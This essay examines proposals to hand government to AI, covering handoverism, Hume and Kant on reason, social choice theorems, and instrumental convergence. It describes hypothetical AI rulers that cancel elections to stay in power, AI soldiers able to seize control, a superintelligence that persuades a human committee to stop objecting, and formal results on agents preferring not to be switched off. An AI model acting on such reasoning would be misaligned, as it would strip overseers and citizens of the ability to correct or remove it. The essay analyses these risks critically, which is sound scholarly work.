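In *Against Against Handover* (2026), an essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander separates "successionism", the view that AI should replace humans or override their interests, from "handoverism", the view that humans should put their own interests first but might serve them best by giving aligned AI positions of control. He rejects the first and finds the second plausible. He regards the state as a provider of services such as public order and redistribution. He argues that we would let robots collect rubbish if they did it more safely and cleanly than people, and he sees no reason to treat legislators differently.

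Alexander's mildest proposal is to build AI soldiers that are loyal to democracy itself and would refuse to take part in a coup. A president who wants to become a tyrant today needs workers to keep the economy going and soldiers to enforce his orders, and many of them believe in democracy. AI could replace both groups, shrinking what selectorate theory calls the ruler's winning coalition to the few people who command the machines. Requiring several officials to approve every military order wouldn't help much, because they could agree to seize power together and share it.

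He calls this "Kemalist AI", presumably after the Turkish army, which saw itself as the guardian of Kemal Atatürk's republic. The comparison is less reassuring than the proposal, because the army overthrew elected governments in 1960 and 1980 in the name of protecting the republic. The regime that followed the 1960 coup hanged the former prime minister. Soldiers who defend democracy on their own initiative have to decide what counts as a threat to it, so Alexander's soldiers would need good judgement as well as loyalty.

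Alexander asks why, if the soldiers were that trustworthy, corrupt politicians should still make the laws. He imagines an American presidential election in 2028 between four well-known politicians and a perfectly aligned Claude 10. The machine is cleverer than its rivals and can't lie. Its only goal is to serve the American people and the world. It asks for advice where it is weak, and it has thought carefully about when to follow its conscience and when to defer to the public. Its policies are also closer to the reader's own views than any other candidate's. Alexander expects readers to insist that it must have a hidden flaw, and he answers Kant's line about crooked wood with a joke about a factory machine that cuts right angles to within a tiny fraction of a millimetre.

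Anyone who accepts this description has little reason to vote against Claude 10, except a belief that a human ought to hold the office. The scenario is therefore a useful test of whether someone objects to machine rule in principle or only doubts that the machine would be good. It doesn't help resolve that doubt, because Alexander stipulates that the machine is perfectly aligned, whereas a real voter would have to judge from speeches, test results and the assurances of the company that built it.

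Another of his proposals would keep more power with citizens. Each person would train an AI on their own political views, and it would negotiate and vote as they would if they were better informed and had thousands of hours to spare. They could always overrule it. According to Teslo, he seems to favour the strongest proposal, in which people would first satisfy themselves that a godlike AI was fully aligned, then ask it to arrange the world as it saw fit. She objects that it is unclear how they could ever satisfy themselves of that.

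### Handing off trust and handing off decisions

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, distinguishes between handing off trust to AI and handing off decisions, a distinction that makes these proposals easier to compare. People hand off trust when they put AI in a position where it could ruin them if it chose to. They hand off decisions when AI in effect decides what happens, even if a person formally approves. A programmer who lets a model write most of her code has handed off some trust, because it could hide a security flaw she would never notice. If she also accepts its design choices without really reading them, she has handed off decisions too.

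The same can happen to a government. In one scenario by Kokotajlo's group, a superintelligent system negotiates a treaty with its Chinese counterpart while a human committee keeps the formal right to object. The committee has stopped using that right because whenever members objected, the system patiently explained why they were wrong and they ended up agreeing.

An AI could be trustworthy without being a good choice of decision-maker. Kokotajlo compares this to a charity's board choosing a chief executive. An honest candidate who would always step down when asked might still have a different attitude to risk from the board's, and lead the charity in a direction the board never wanted. Conversely, an adviser with excellent judgement might be planning to take over.

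Alexander orders his proposals from weakest to strongest, which makes sense as a ranking of how much the machine would decide but is misleading about how much trust each proposal requires. His AI soldiers would make few political decisions, but they would hold nearly all the force in the country and could seize power at any time. A President Claude who faced human soldiers, courts and a legislature would make far more decisions but be much easier to remove. The AI soldiers look like the most modest proposal, yet they require almost as much confidence in the machine's motives as the proposal in which it arranges the whole world.

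Kokotajlo expects powerful people to trust AI before it is safe, and to hand over decisions only after human involvement has become mostly a hindrance. He accepts that handing off trust might be justified if the alternative were worse, for instance if an arms race were about to become a world war, or if two countries needed AI to enforce a treaty because neither believed the other's promises. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends that the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. According to ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*, researchers would spend the last years of the delay learning to train honest, altruistic AI and to verify that they had succeeded. People would begin to give AI control of infrastructure and the armed forces only after that.

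### What the proposals take for granted

Almost all the later writers would remove greed, fear and favouritism from the ruler and add something to guide it, such as Asimov's rule about humanity, Yudkowsky's procedure or the compassion that Bentham's Bulldog hopes for. A ruler that merely lacked passions would be like Weber's official, who would serve an invader as faithfully as his own government. These proposals all depend on engineers being able to give a machine good ends, and writers who want such machines in use soon also need a way to check that the engineers have succeeded.

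These proposals also assume that the machine would keep its good character after it became ruler. Most of the evidence that Bentham's Bulldog asks for would come from a time when people could still take away the machine's power. Evidence about human candidates has the same weakness.

Alexander and Bentham's Bulldog also judge governments mainly by their results. Someone who values self-government for its own sake could agree that the machine would make better decisions and still refuse to let it rule. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, takes roughly this view in a statement that thezvi reprints in *Being Against Handoverism*, although he also doubts that the results would be better.

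Much of the case for machine rule rests on comparison with the alternatives. Bentham's Bulldog thinks AI will probably make most important decisions in the long run whatever we do, so the choice is between good and bad versions of machine rule. thezvi dislikes handoverism but knows of only one better alternative, which is not to build superintelligence. If governments could stop it from being built, unaligned machines and tyrants who own obedient ones would no longer be among the alternatives, and the argument for handing over power would have to rest on the faults of ordinary human government.

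## Can reason alone govern?

The proposals to put a machine in charge assume that reason can govern if the reasoner is good enough. Several arguments suggest that it can't. Reason may supply no goals of its own, or may work badly without emotion. Even if a ruler has a good goal and reasons well, its subjects' wishes may not add up to any consistent policy, or it may be unable to find out what those wishes are. Theorists have proved some of these limits, but a better machine might overcome others.

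### Where a ruler's ends come from

The Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, part of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), that reason alone cannot motivate anyone to act. He thought reason could only work out relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, and discover what causes what. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay his debts, and the arithmetic alone would not motivate him to pay them. Learning that one thing causes another also gives no motive to someone who cares about neither. Hume added that only an impulse can oppose an impulse, so reason, which he called "the slave of the passions", can't resist a passion either.

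Hume argues that a passion can be unreasonable only if it rests on a false belief or leads someone to choose means that won't work. A man who wants a fruit because he expects it to be delicious stops wanting it when he learns that it isn't. But if his beliefs are true and his means effective, what he wants isn't contrary to reason, even if he would rather see the whole world destroyed than get a scratch on his finger.

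If Hume is right, a machine could know that a flood will drown 300 people in a town tomorrow unless someone lays sandbags, and still do nothing without making any mistake in reasoning. A ruler with no passions at all would have no motive to act, so it wouldn't govern, impartially or otherwise.

Hume also explained why people miss this. Some passions, such as benevolence and kindness to children, are so calm that we mistake them for reason. The fair, unexcitable ruler whom people imagine is probably someone with strong calm passions.

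Engineers can, however, give a machine a goal. A system that ranked actions by expected lives saved would send the sandbags, whether or not it felt anything. It would still need something to play the role of Hume's passions, but a goal written in software might be enough. So Hume's argument, if sound, rules out government by reason alone but not government by machine.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave Hume's separation of reason from goals its modern form in the orthogonality thesis, which treats intelligence and final goals as independent. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. A machine could be brilliant in this sense and want only to count the grains of sand on a beach. The thesis is about which minds are possible, not which ones engineers are likely to build.

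Bostrom argues that the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. Suppose that some beliefs, such as the belief that cruelty is wrong, do motivate everyone who holds them. A machine might still have other desires strong enough to override that motivation, or might be highly intelligent without ever forming such beliefs. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony on Tuesday over a pinprick on Monday. Parfit thought this irrational, but the man might still be excellent at planning.

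In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong admits that the thesis is false if taken literally. A machine whose goal was to be stupid wouldn't stay intelligent for long, and a goal that took five planets' worth of material to describe would cripple any agent that had it. He sets such cases aside and argues that anyone who thinks a superintelligence has to be moral must also think that nobody could build an oracle that accurately predicts the results of any action. If someone did build one, someone else could connect it to an ordinary AI whose goal was, say, to make one family rich. The AI would use the oracle to predict the result of each possible action and take the most profitable one, and together they would act as a superintelligence with that goal.

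This is a strong argument against the claim that every possible superintelligence would be good. It is a weaker guide to the machines people will actually train, because Armstrong assumes an oracle that answers anyone, while a real one might have its own values and refuse.

Some critics think the thesis separates intelligence from values too sharply. According to *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so evolved intelligence always comes with values. That seems right about animals, but it offers little reassurance about an artificial ruler, because those values are the ones that kept the animal alive, and a ruler that cared most about its own survival would be dangerous.

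More encouragingly, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) notes that language models already understand morality well, which makes them less likely to misread a carelessly worded goal. Such a model, told to end hunger, would know that nobody wanted it to kill the hungry. But a governor's moral understanding would also have to guide its actions, since swindlers understand honesty and cheat anyway. The orthogonality thesis gives no reason to expect this to happen by itself, or to think that training can't achieve it.

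### Kant's answer to Hume

Immanuel Kant agreed with Hume about much of everyday reasoning. In *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals*, he observes that a doctor's method for curing a man and a poisoner's method for killing him are equally good as methods. But he thought we could also use reason to judge a person's principles, by asking whether everyone could act on them. Suppose a man considers borrowing money by promising to repay it, knowing that he won't. If everyone in difficulty did this, nobody would believe such promises, and he couldn't borrow money this way. He can't consistently want everyone to adopt his principle, so for Kant it would be contrary to reason to act on it, however badly he needs the money.

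Kant, in the *Critique of Practical Reason*, maintained that the moral law can move people to act without help from any desire. They feel it as a command because their inclinations often conflict with it. A being with what he called a holy will, such as God, would have no contrary inclinations. It would necessarily do right, so telling it what it ought to do would make no sense.

That sounds very like the incorruptible ruler. Kant thought finite beings could only approach holiness, but the finite beings he knew had bodies and appetites, and a machine might have neither. Bojanowski, in *Is Perfect AI Angelic?*, considers this comparison and rejects it. He is writing about deep-learning systems, not AI with general human abilities. Even if such a system always did what Kant's law requires, he argues, it would be following statistical patterns without grasping the reasons behind them, so it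 would only imitate morality. Bojanowski is mainly concerned with what this means for whether the machine has dignity. For the machine's subjects, the problem is mostly reliability, because a ruler that had merely learned which actions people approve of might go wrong in a situation unlike any in its training.

It is also hard to derive a whole government from Kant's law, which tests principles that somebody already has some reason to consider. People start by wanting to be happy, and Kant argues that they can rationally make this wish a law only if they include the happiness of others. A machine that wants nothing has no such starting point. Kantians can reply that rational beings matter in themselves, which would give even a ruler without wants something to protect. But the ruler couldn't use that principle to choose between a 30% and a 35% income tax, since everyone could consistently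 live under either rate.

Kant also saw that nobody could confirm a holy will by watching it. He admits that no example can prove someone acted purely from duty, because a hidden fear of disgrace may have played a part. Similarly, a machine that people can still switch off might behave well only to avoid being switched off, although researchers may eventually inspect its motives more directly than anyone can inspect a person's.

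### Whether there are moral facts for a ruler to find

Hume and Kant disagreed about motives, but a governor can respond correctly to moral reasons only if such reasons exist. Philosophers in metaethics, the study of what morality is, give very different answers about whether they do, and each has consequences for an artificial ruler.

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If they are right, and if understanding these truths is enough to make a rational being act on them, a sufficiently rational machine would become good by itself. *Against Coercion* (2026) adds that an AI that was a genuine moral agent would become good whether or not its designers wanted it to. A tyrant's engineers could then fail to make their machine obedient. Armstrong finds this hard to believe, because designers who expected their machine to become moral would use every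 method they knew to prevent it.

Moral truth might not favour humans, either. *What might superintelligences value?* (Oxford University Press, 2015) raises the possibility that superintelligences would discover some cosmic purpose to which we are irrelevant. Even machines designed to be friendly might then reluctantly set us aside. This is speculative, and it draws little on Kant, whose moral law protects every rational being, including humans. But it shows that predicting a machine will find the right values is different from predicting it will look after us.

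Other realists think that someone can know what is right and not care. If so, a machine could be excellent at moral philosophy and still rule terribly. Its makers would have to give it the motive to act on what it knew, just as they would if Hume were right.

Relativists think moral claims are true only relative to a culture or a person's outlook. If they are right, the machine's makers would have to choose an outlook, and people with a different one could fairly complain that it wasn't theirs, however even-handedly the machine applied it. Expressivists think moral judgements express attitudes, such as approval, and don't describe facts. On this view, a machine that called a tax unjust would be expressing an attitude that came from its training, or something that worked like one, and people who disagreed wouldn't be making a factual mistake.

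The error theorist J. L. Mackie went further, arguing in *Ethics* (1977) that moral claims are attempts to describe objective facts, but that no such facts exist. If he was right, no governor could respond correctly to moral facts, because there are none. A machine could still help people get things they want, such as clean water and protection from violence. But it couldn't justify overruling them by saying that it knew better than they did what was right.

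Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, warns that meta-ethical theories may not transfer easily to machines, because philosophers developed them to explain human morality. Lu would credit an AI with its own ethics if it could work out moral principles for itself, intend to act on them and revise them when they conflicted. He compares this with the board game Go, in which professionals now study moves that the program AlphaGo discovered. The comparison makes machine moral insight easier to imagine, but players can test a strange Go move by seeing whether it wins games, and there is no equivalent test for a strange moral principle. People might therefore be unable to tell a moral insight from an error.

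### Whether a reasoner needs emotion

The neurologist Antonio Damasio argued that people reason badly about their own lives when they lose the emotions that guide them. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), he described a patient he called Elliot, who had lost part of his frontal lobes to a brain tumour and the surgery to remove it. Elliot still did well on tests of intelligence and memory, but he lost his job, his savings and his marriage. He said that subjects that used to move him no longer did. In one test he thought of many ways to handle awkward social situations, then said he still wouldn't know what to do.

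Another of Damasio's patients spent nearly half an hour listing reasons for and against two possible appointment dates. When Damasio finally suggested one of them, the patient accepted it immediately.

Damasio and his colleagues studied this problem with the Iowa gambling task, in which players turn over 100 cards from four decks to win play money. In two of the decks, every card wins $100, but occasional penalties total $1,250 for every ten cards, so the player loses $250 per ten cards. Cards in the other two decks win only $50 each, but the penalties total $250 for every ten cards, so the player gains $250.

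*Deciding Advantageously Before Knowing the Advantageous Strategy* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 1997) reports how ten healthy people and six patients with damage to the lower middle part of the frontal lobes did on the task. Before the healthy players could explain what was wrong with the bad decks, they began to avoid them and to sweat slightly when about to choose from them. Seven of the ten eventually worked out what was wrong, and the other three played well anyway. Three of the six patients also worked it out but kept choosing the bad decks. None of the patients sweated in anticipation. Damasio took this as evidence that bodily feelings steer people away from bad choices, and that knowledge may not be enough without them.

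Later studies weakened this interpretation. In *A Reexamination of the Evidence for the Somatic Marker Hypothesis* (2004), Maia and McClelland asked 20 healthy players more detailed questions. Players who chose well could nearly always say which decks were better, so unconscious feelings needn't explain their success. Fellows and Farah (2005), in *Different Underlying Impairments in Decision-making*, noted that the bad decks pay well for the first few cards, so players have to unlearn an early preference. When they rearranged the cards to remove this advantage, patients with the same kind of damage played about as well as healthy people. The patients may have trouble changing course after a good start. Most of these studies also involved few patients, and a brain injury rarely removes only emotion.

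Even if Damasio is right about people, his evidence doesn't show that every reasoner needs emotion. A short program that kept a running average for each deck would soon find that two of them lose about $25 a card and the others gain about $25. It would choose well without any bodily reaction. But its programmer would have specified that more money is better, and when to stop trying decks and settle on one. Emotions seem to do both jobs in people, by making some outcomes matter and by cutting deliberation short. Any ruler, with or without emotions, needs some way of doing them, or it could end up like the patient with the two dates.

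Another worry is that an unfeeling ruler couldn't understand its subjects. Oxford University Press's essay claims that a superintelligence could reliably benefit people only if it understood first-hand what it is like to have painful experiences and goals that can fail, but it gives little argument for this. A vet can treat dogs well without knowing what it is like to be a dog, though vets do know what pain is like. We would need experiments to find out whether a machine could learn enough from human behaviour and testimony alone, because philosophers are unlikely to settle the question.

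### Turning many preferences into one policy

Suppose a ruler wants to serve its people by doing what they prefer. When they disagree, it needs a rule for combining their rankings of the options into a single ranking for society. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951) that no rule can meet all of a short list of modest-sounding conditions.

His theorem applies when at least two people, but not infinitely many, rank at least three options. Each person can compare any two options, possibly as a tie, and is consistent, so that someone who ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, also ranks A at least as high as C. The rule must produce a ranking for society that is complete and consistent in the same way. In the version that Arrow published in 1963, the conditions are these:

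- The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- If everybody prefers A to B, society prefers A to B.
- Society's ranking of A and B depends only on how each person ranks A against B, and not on where anyone places C.
- There is no dictator, meaning one person whose preference for any option over another always becomes society's preference, whatever everybody else wants.

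No rule satisfies all four. Majority voting fails because it can give inconsistent results. Suppose a town can afford only one of a hospital, a school or a road. Anna ranks them hospital, school, road. Ben ranks them school, road, hospital, and Carla ranks them road, hospital, school. Anna and Carla prefer the hospital to the school, Anna and Ben prefer the school to the road, and Ben and Carla prefer the road to the hospital. Whatever the ruler builds, two of the three residents would prefer the same alternative.

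A cleverer ruler couldn't resolve this by reasoning. Each option is ranked first once, second once and last once, so any method that treats the residents alike and the options alike must produce a tie. If the ruler holds a vote between two options and then a vote between the winner and the third, the order determines the result. The road wins if the first vote is between the hospital and the school, but the hospital wins if the first vote is between the school and the road. The ruler could also draw lots, which would be fair, but the decision would then depend on luck.

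Such cycles can't occur when, for example, an odd number of people each rank tax rates by how close they are to a favourite rate. But a ruler can't count on its subjects' preferences to follow a pattern like this.

A machine that ignored what people wanted wouldn't be a dictator in Arrow's sense, because his dictator is one of the people whose preferences the rule takes into account. It would instead violate his unanimity condition if it ever chose against a preference everyone shared.

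The economist Amartya Sen replied that Arrow's conditions leave out most of what we would want to know. Anna's ranking shows that she prefers the hospital, but not whether she would die without it or just have a longer bus ride. In *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), Sen showed that the theorem still holds if we measure each person's welfare on a separate scale, but not if we can compare one person's welfare with another's. The comparisons needn't be exact. Sen pointed out that we can judge that the burning of Rome harmed other Romans more than it pleased Nero.

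This is a real way out, and a machine with good information about people's lives might make such comparisons better than politicians do. It would still have to decide what to do with them. Suppose that it rates each resident's welfare from 0 to 10 under each policy:

| Policy | Anna | Ben | Carla | Total | Worst-off person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 10 | 1 | 6 | 17 | 1 |
| School | 5 | 5 | 4 | 14 | 4 |
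| Road | 2 | 3 | 8 | 13 | 2 |

The residents rank the policies just as they did before. A ruler that wants the highest total builds the hospital, while one that wants the worst-off person to do as well as possible builds the school. A ruler could compromise by counting the worst-off person's welfare an extra *k* times. The hospital then scores 17 + *k* and the school 14 + 4*k*, so the ruler builds the hospital if *k* is less than 1 and the school if it is more. Perhaps some value of *k* is morally correct and a wise enough machine could find it, but not by measuring welfare more accurately, because the numbers in the table are already perfectly accurate.

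Sætra (2020), in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, would leave such choices to people. Citizens or politicians would decide on a society's goals and basic values, and AI would find the policies that best achieve them. This is probably the most sensible way to divide the work, but the two halves are hard to separate, and Sætra acknowledges that technical questions are political too. Everyone can endorse the goal "treat the sick fairly", but a formula for hospital waiting lists also has to include a weight like *k*. A government needs thousands of such formulas, and the AI will set any weights that people don't.

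### Finding out what people know and want

A real ruler would also need a source for numbers like those in the table. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner could collect the knowledge an economy runs on. Much of that knowledge is local and soon out of date, such as which ship is about to sail half empty. Prices let people use each other's knowledge without collecting it. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and a factory on the other side of the world uses less tin even if no one there has heard of the mine. Sætra lists this problem among the standard objections to rule by experts, since no small group can know as much about people's affairs as the people themselves do.

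The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in *The Computer and the Market* (1967) that a computer could solve the planner's equations in less than a second. That was too optimistic about the computers of 1967, but the amount of information is no longer a convincing obstacle. If 10 million people each supplied 1,000 numbers, the 10 billion numbers would take up about 80 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. Sensors and personal AI assistants could keep them up to date.

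Hayek's defenders can answer that much of this knowledge doesn't exist as numbers. A cook may not know how much saffron she wants until she sees the price. Kant made a similar point about happiness, which he thought nobody could define even for himself. A man who wishes for riches may get envy and anxiety with them, and one who wishes for a long life may get a long misery. To know what would make him happy, a person would have to be omniscient. A ruler trying to make everyone happy would therefore need information that even its subjects don't have.

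These difficulties are serious, but nobody has proved that they can't be overcome. A machine could try policies on a small scale, watch what happened and correct its mistakes. It might learn to predict some people's choices better than they can themselves. It could also leave most economic decisions to markets, as many human governments do, in which case Hayek's argument wouldn't count against it.

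Dishonesty is harder to deal with. Frightened people hide their opinions from a dictator, but people also have reasons to mislead a ruler whom nobody fears. Suppose the town votes between the hospital and the school, and then between the winner and the road. If everyone votes sincerely, the road, Anna's last choice, wins. If she pretends to prefer the school, her second choice, to the hospital, the school wins the first vote and then beats the road.

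The philosopher Allan Gibbard, in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (1973), and the economist Mark Satterthwaite, in a 1975 paper, independently proved that almost every voting rule sometimes lets people gain by misreporting their preferences. Their result covers any rule that picks a single winner from people's reported rankings without using chance, accepts every possible ranking, and has at least three options that can win. Under such a rule, either one particular person always gets whichever of those options they rank highest, or somebody can sometimes gain by misreporting their ranking.

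Watching people instead of asking them doesn't solve the problem if they know about it and can change their behaviour. A ruler that builds clinics wherever residents visit the doctor most often gives them a reason to go more often. Gibbard's result covers this kind of case too, because he proved a more general theorem about procedures in which people can take any kind of action, not only fill in ballots.

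Faster computers and better sensors can reduce Hayek's problem, but a ruler can escape Arrow's theorem, or Gibbard and Satterthwaite's, only by giving up one of its conditions. The same is true of parliaments and electorates, so the theorems are no reason to prefer human rulers to artificial ones. They do count against the hope that a machine could carry out the will of the people without making any controversial choices.

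Giving up a condition can be practical. If people care only about how far a tax rate is from their favourite, the ruler can ask everyone for their preferred rate and choose the middle answer. Someone who wants 20% when the middle answer is 30% gains nothing by asking for 5%, because the middle answer would still be 30%. Misreporting may also be difficult even when it could help. Anna's trick worked only because she could guess how Ben and Carla would vote.

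Another method uses money. Suppose a footbridge would be worth £30 to Anna, but its noise would do £10 of harm to Ben and £15 to Carla. The ruler builds it because the benefit is greater than the harm, and charges Anna £25 because her answer changed the result and caused the others that much harm. Anna can't gain by lying. If she claimed the bridge was worth less than £25 to her, she would lose something worth £30 to save £25. But the ruler can't give her payment to Ben and Carla, or they would have a reason to exaggerate the noise. The ruler also assumes that a pound matters equally to everyone, which gives rich people more influence than poor ones.

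A machine that could read preferences directly from people's brains wouldn't need to reward honesty, because nobody could lie to it. No theorem rules this out. Such a machine would solve the ruler's information problem by taking away its subjects' last privacy, that of their own thoughts.

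## Would absolute power corrupt an agent without human passions?

Suppose engineers build an artificial ruler and give it power nobody can take back. Whether it would stay good depends partly on why power corrupts people. If the cause lies in human biology, a machine could escape it, but some possible causes would affect any agent with goals.

### Rebels who mean what they say

In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky offered an evolutionary explanation for why power corrupts. A prehistoric chief who used his position to take many wives and give his children more meat would have left more descendants than one who didn't. But nobody would have supported a would-be chief who announced such a plan, and people lie too badly to hide one reliably. Natural selection could therefore favour men who didn't plan to abuse power but did so once they had it. As a young rebel, such a man would honestly believe that the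 old chief was corrupt and that the tribe needed a better one. Once in charge, he would find that he enjoyed power and think it fair for his own children to eat first.

If this is right, it is hard to tell whether power changes a ruler or reveals what he was already like. The rebel's motives do change when he wins, but he was born with the capacity to enjoy power. Because he didn't know he had it, even a perfect lie detector would not have revealed it beforehand.

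Yudkowsky gives little evidence for this, and accepts that some readers will call it a just-so story. He also mentions that hunter-gatherer bands tend to be more egalitarian than farming tribes, so powerful chiefs may have been rare for much of prehistory. His most direct evidence is his own experience. After a reporter wrote an unfair article about him, he realised he could publish his own one-sided account and nobody would challenge it. The thought gave him a rush of pleasure that took a few minutes to fade. This is a believable description of temptation, but it doesn't show where the temptation came from.

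One reader objected that the theory fails to explain the worst rulers. Hitler and Stalin could have had almost any luxury, but they mainly used their power to gain more power and to hurt people they considered enemies. Yudkowsky could reply that no prehistoric chief ruled millions of people, so evolved appetites might misfire on that scale. But then his theory predicts little about modern dictators. Another reader suggested that Stalin may have thought communism was worth the labour camps long before he could build any, in which case power only let him act on his beliefs.

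A further objection would also apply to machines. On this reader's view, morality is a way for people of roughly equal power to settle their conflicts, and anyone strong enough to push the others aside no longer needs it, whatever their psychology. Glaucon said something similar about the ring of Gyges. The objection is a good reason to fear a machine that treats people well only because it benefits from cooperation. A machine that cared about people for their own sake would still have a reason to treat them well after it became stronger than they were.

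In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, Yudkowsky argues that power would not corrupt a "Friendly AI" (one with goals that are good for people). The human tendency to be corrupted by power depends on particular brain circuits that evolved, and these wouldn't appear in a machine by accident.

That seems right about the circuits, but it is less reassuring about current AI than about the carefully designed program he had in mind. Today's models learn from human writing, which includes the excuses of many powerful people, so they could learn to imitate the pattern without the biology. Training could also reproduce the evolutionary process more directly. If developers kept copying whichever AI agents earned the most money, and the top earners exploited weaker agents whenever nobody could stop them, later generations would probably do the same.

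### Distrusting one's own reasons

Yudkowsky concludes that people should not cheat to seize power, even when doing so would benefit their tribe. He compares the human brain to corrupted hardware. If the brain makes seizing power look noble whether or not it is, then looking noble is weak evidence that it is.

In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 people who consider seizing power would really improve things, and 45 of those 50 believe they would. But 570 of the other 950 believe it too, because ambition makes the idea attractive. Only 45 of the 615 believers, or about 7%, are right, so the belief is weak evidence. If unbiased machines made the same mistake in only 19 of the 950 cases, 45 of 64 believers, or about 70%, would be right. Yudkowsky therefore doesn't think AIs that judged their own reliability accurately would need the rule. He wouldn't push someone in front of a train to save five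 others, but he says it wouldn't alarm him if a Friendly AI with no better alternative decided to do so.

This exemption depends on the machine having the right goals, and a machine with slightly wrong goals would claim it just as confidently. Barrington (2023) argues in *Absolutist AI* that this is why AI needs absolute prohibitions. An AI that wants to kill millions of innocent people might be right that this is for the best, but its goals are much more likely to be wrong. If the chance that such an act is right is one in a million, and the chance that faulty goals would make the AI want it is one in a thousand, then an AI that wants it almost certainly has faulty goals.

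A prohibition on killing can't cover every tiny risk, or the AI could never send out a delivery van. Barrington proposes that the AI estimate how seriously an act is likely to violate its duties and then round the result. If it rounded to the nearest thousandth of a death, a van journey with a one-in-ten-million chance of killing someone would count as zero, and the AI could judge the journey by its benefits. This works well for individual acts but less well for governing a country. A new motorway will almost certainly lead to somebody's death, so a ruler would need a much coarser scale, and whoever set that scale would decide how many deaths the ruler could ignore.

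### Power as a means to almost any end

Another of Yudkowsky's readers distinguished power over other people from the ability to achieve one's goals. Evolution may be needed to explain why people enjoy power over others, but any agent with goals has a reason to want the ability to achieve them. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro made this argument in 2008, and Nick Bostrom developed it in 2012 as the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that some means are useful for so many different final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

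Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, lists commonly proposed instrumental goals, including staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, and acquiring resources and information. For example, a robot must stay in existence to fetch coffee. According to *Institutional AI* (2026), even a machine whose only goal was to calculate digits of pi would have reasons to acquire unlimited resources and eliminate potential threats.

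A ruler with much better goals would have similar reasons. A machine whose goal is to save children's lives might calculate that it would save 10,000 more next year than the government that would replace it, and so cancel the election. A year later, it would make the same calculation again. It would take no pleasure in office and would step down at once if it expected its successor to do better.

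Strictly speaking, power hasn't corrupted this machine, because it still wants what it wanted on its first day. But people can no longer remove it, even if it has overestimated its own performance or if saving children's lives shouldn't have been its only goal. A ruler that also valued people's right to choose their government might have held the election. Instrumental convergence gives an agent a reason to keep power, but its other values can outweigh that reason.

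### Counting possible goals

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) turns part of this argument into a theorem. In a simple example, a machine can either let people switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose later between growing wheat, building roads and counting sand. We know nothing about its goals, so we assign values to the four outcomes at random, which makes each equally likely to be the one it values most. Staying on is then best three times in four, even if the machine has no special attachment to its own survival.

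The general proof works by swapping values between outcomes. If being switched off has the highest value, swapping its value with that of growing wheat makes growing wheat the best outcome, so the machine should stay on. Each assignment of values that makes being switched off best has a different partner of this kind, so staying on must be best in at least half of all the ways to arrange the same values. In the example, staying on is best in 18 of the 24 possible rankings.

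Turner and colleagues proved versions of this for agents that move through a finite number of situations and always choose the best action for their goals. They apply it to the video game Pac-Man, where the game ends in a single final situation if a ghost catches the player, whereas escaping leaves thousands of others within reach. A player who cares only about long-run average results should therefore avoid the ghosts under most goals, including goals unrelated to the game's score. The 2022 paper *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* extends the result to many decision procedures that don't always choose the best action.

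They measure power by how well an agent could do, on average, across many different goals. If each outcome has a random value between 0 and 1, an agent stuck with one outcome gets 1/2 on average, and an agent that can choose between *n* outcomes gets *n*/(*n* + 1). Adding a second option raises the average by about 0.17, but adding the hundredth raises it by only about 0.0001. In this simple case, at least, an agent with many options would give up very little to get more.

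### Why trained goals are different

The theorem counts possible goals without estimating how likely each one is. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify good goals, but add that it may be hard to specify goals that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. Turner has since written that concentrating on agents that behave optimally was a serious mistake, though he still finds the theorems interesting.

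In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad explains the problem with an example about himself. He could help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and he values only the first. There are 24 ways to rank these four acts, and 18 of them put a crime first, the same proportion that favoured staying on in the machine example. Nobody would conclude that he had a three-in-four chance of becoming a criminal, because his upbringing didn't pick his values at random. Adding more crimes to the list wouldn't make him more dangerous either.

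He also imagines replacing the machine's off state with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless activities, such as counting sheep, that the machine can never leave once it enters. If Dreamland contained ten outcomes and staying out of it led to three, random goals would favour Dreamland 10 times in 13. If counting outcomes were a good guide to what machines will do, we could solve the problem of dangerous AI by telling them about Dreamland. It is much more plausible that counting outcomes is a poor guide.

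Thorstad adds that an agent can find something useful without being willing to do anything to get it. Most people would find a million pounds useful, but few would rob a bank for it even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law. Fewer still want to rule the world. An argument that AI will disempower humanity has to show that AI would want power that badly, and he thinks existing arguments don't.

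These are strong objections to the counting argument but weaker evidence that trained goals will be good. Thorstad asked the model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research if it were a superintelligence told to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It refused, but it had no power and nothing to gain from the plan. The ruler that cancelled elections is also a problem for his argument, because its goal of saving children's lives was neither random nor monstrous, and engineers might easily choose it.

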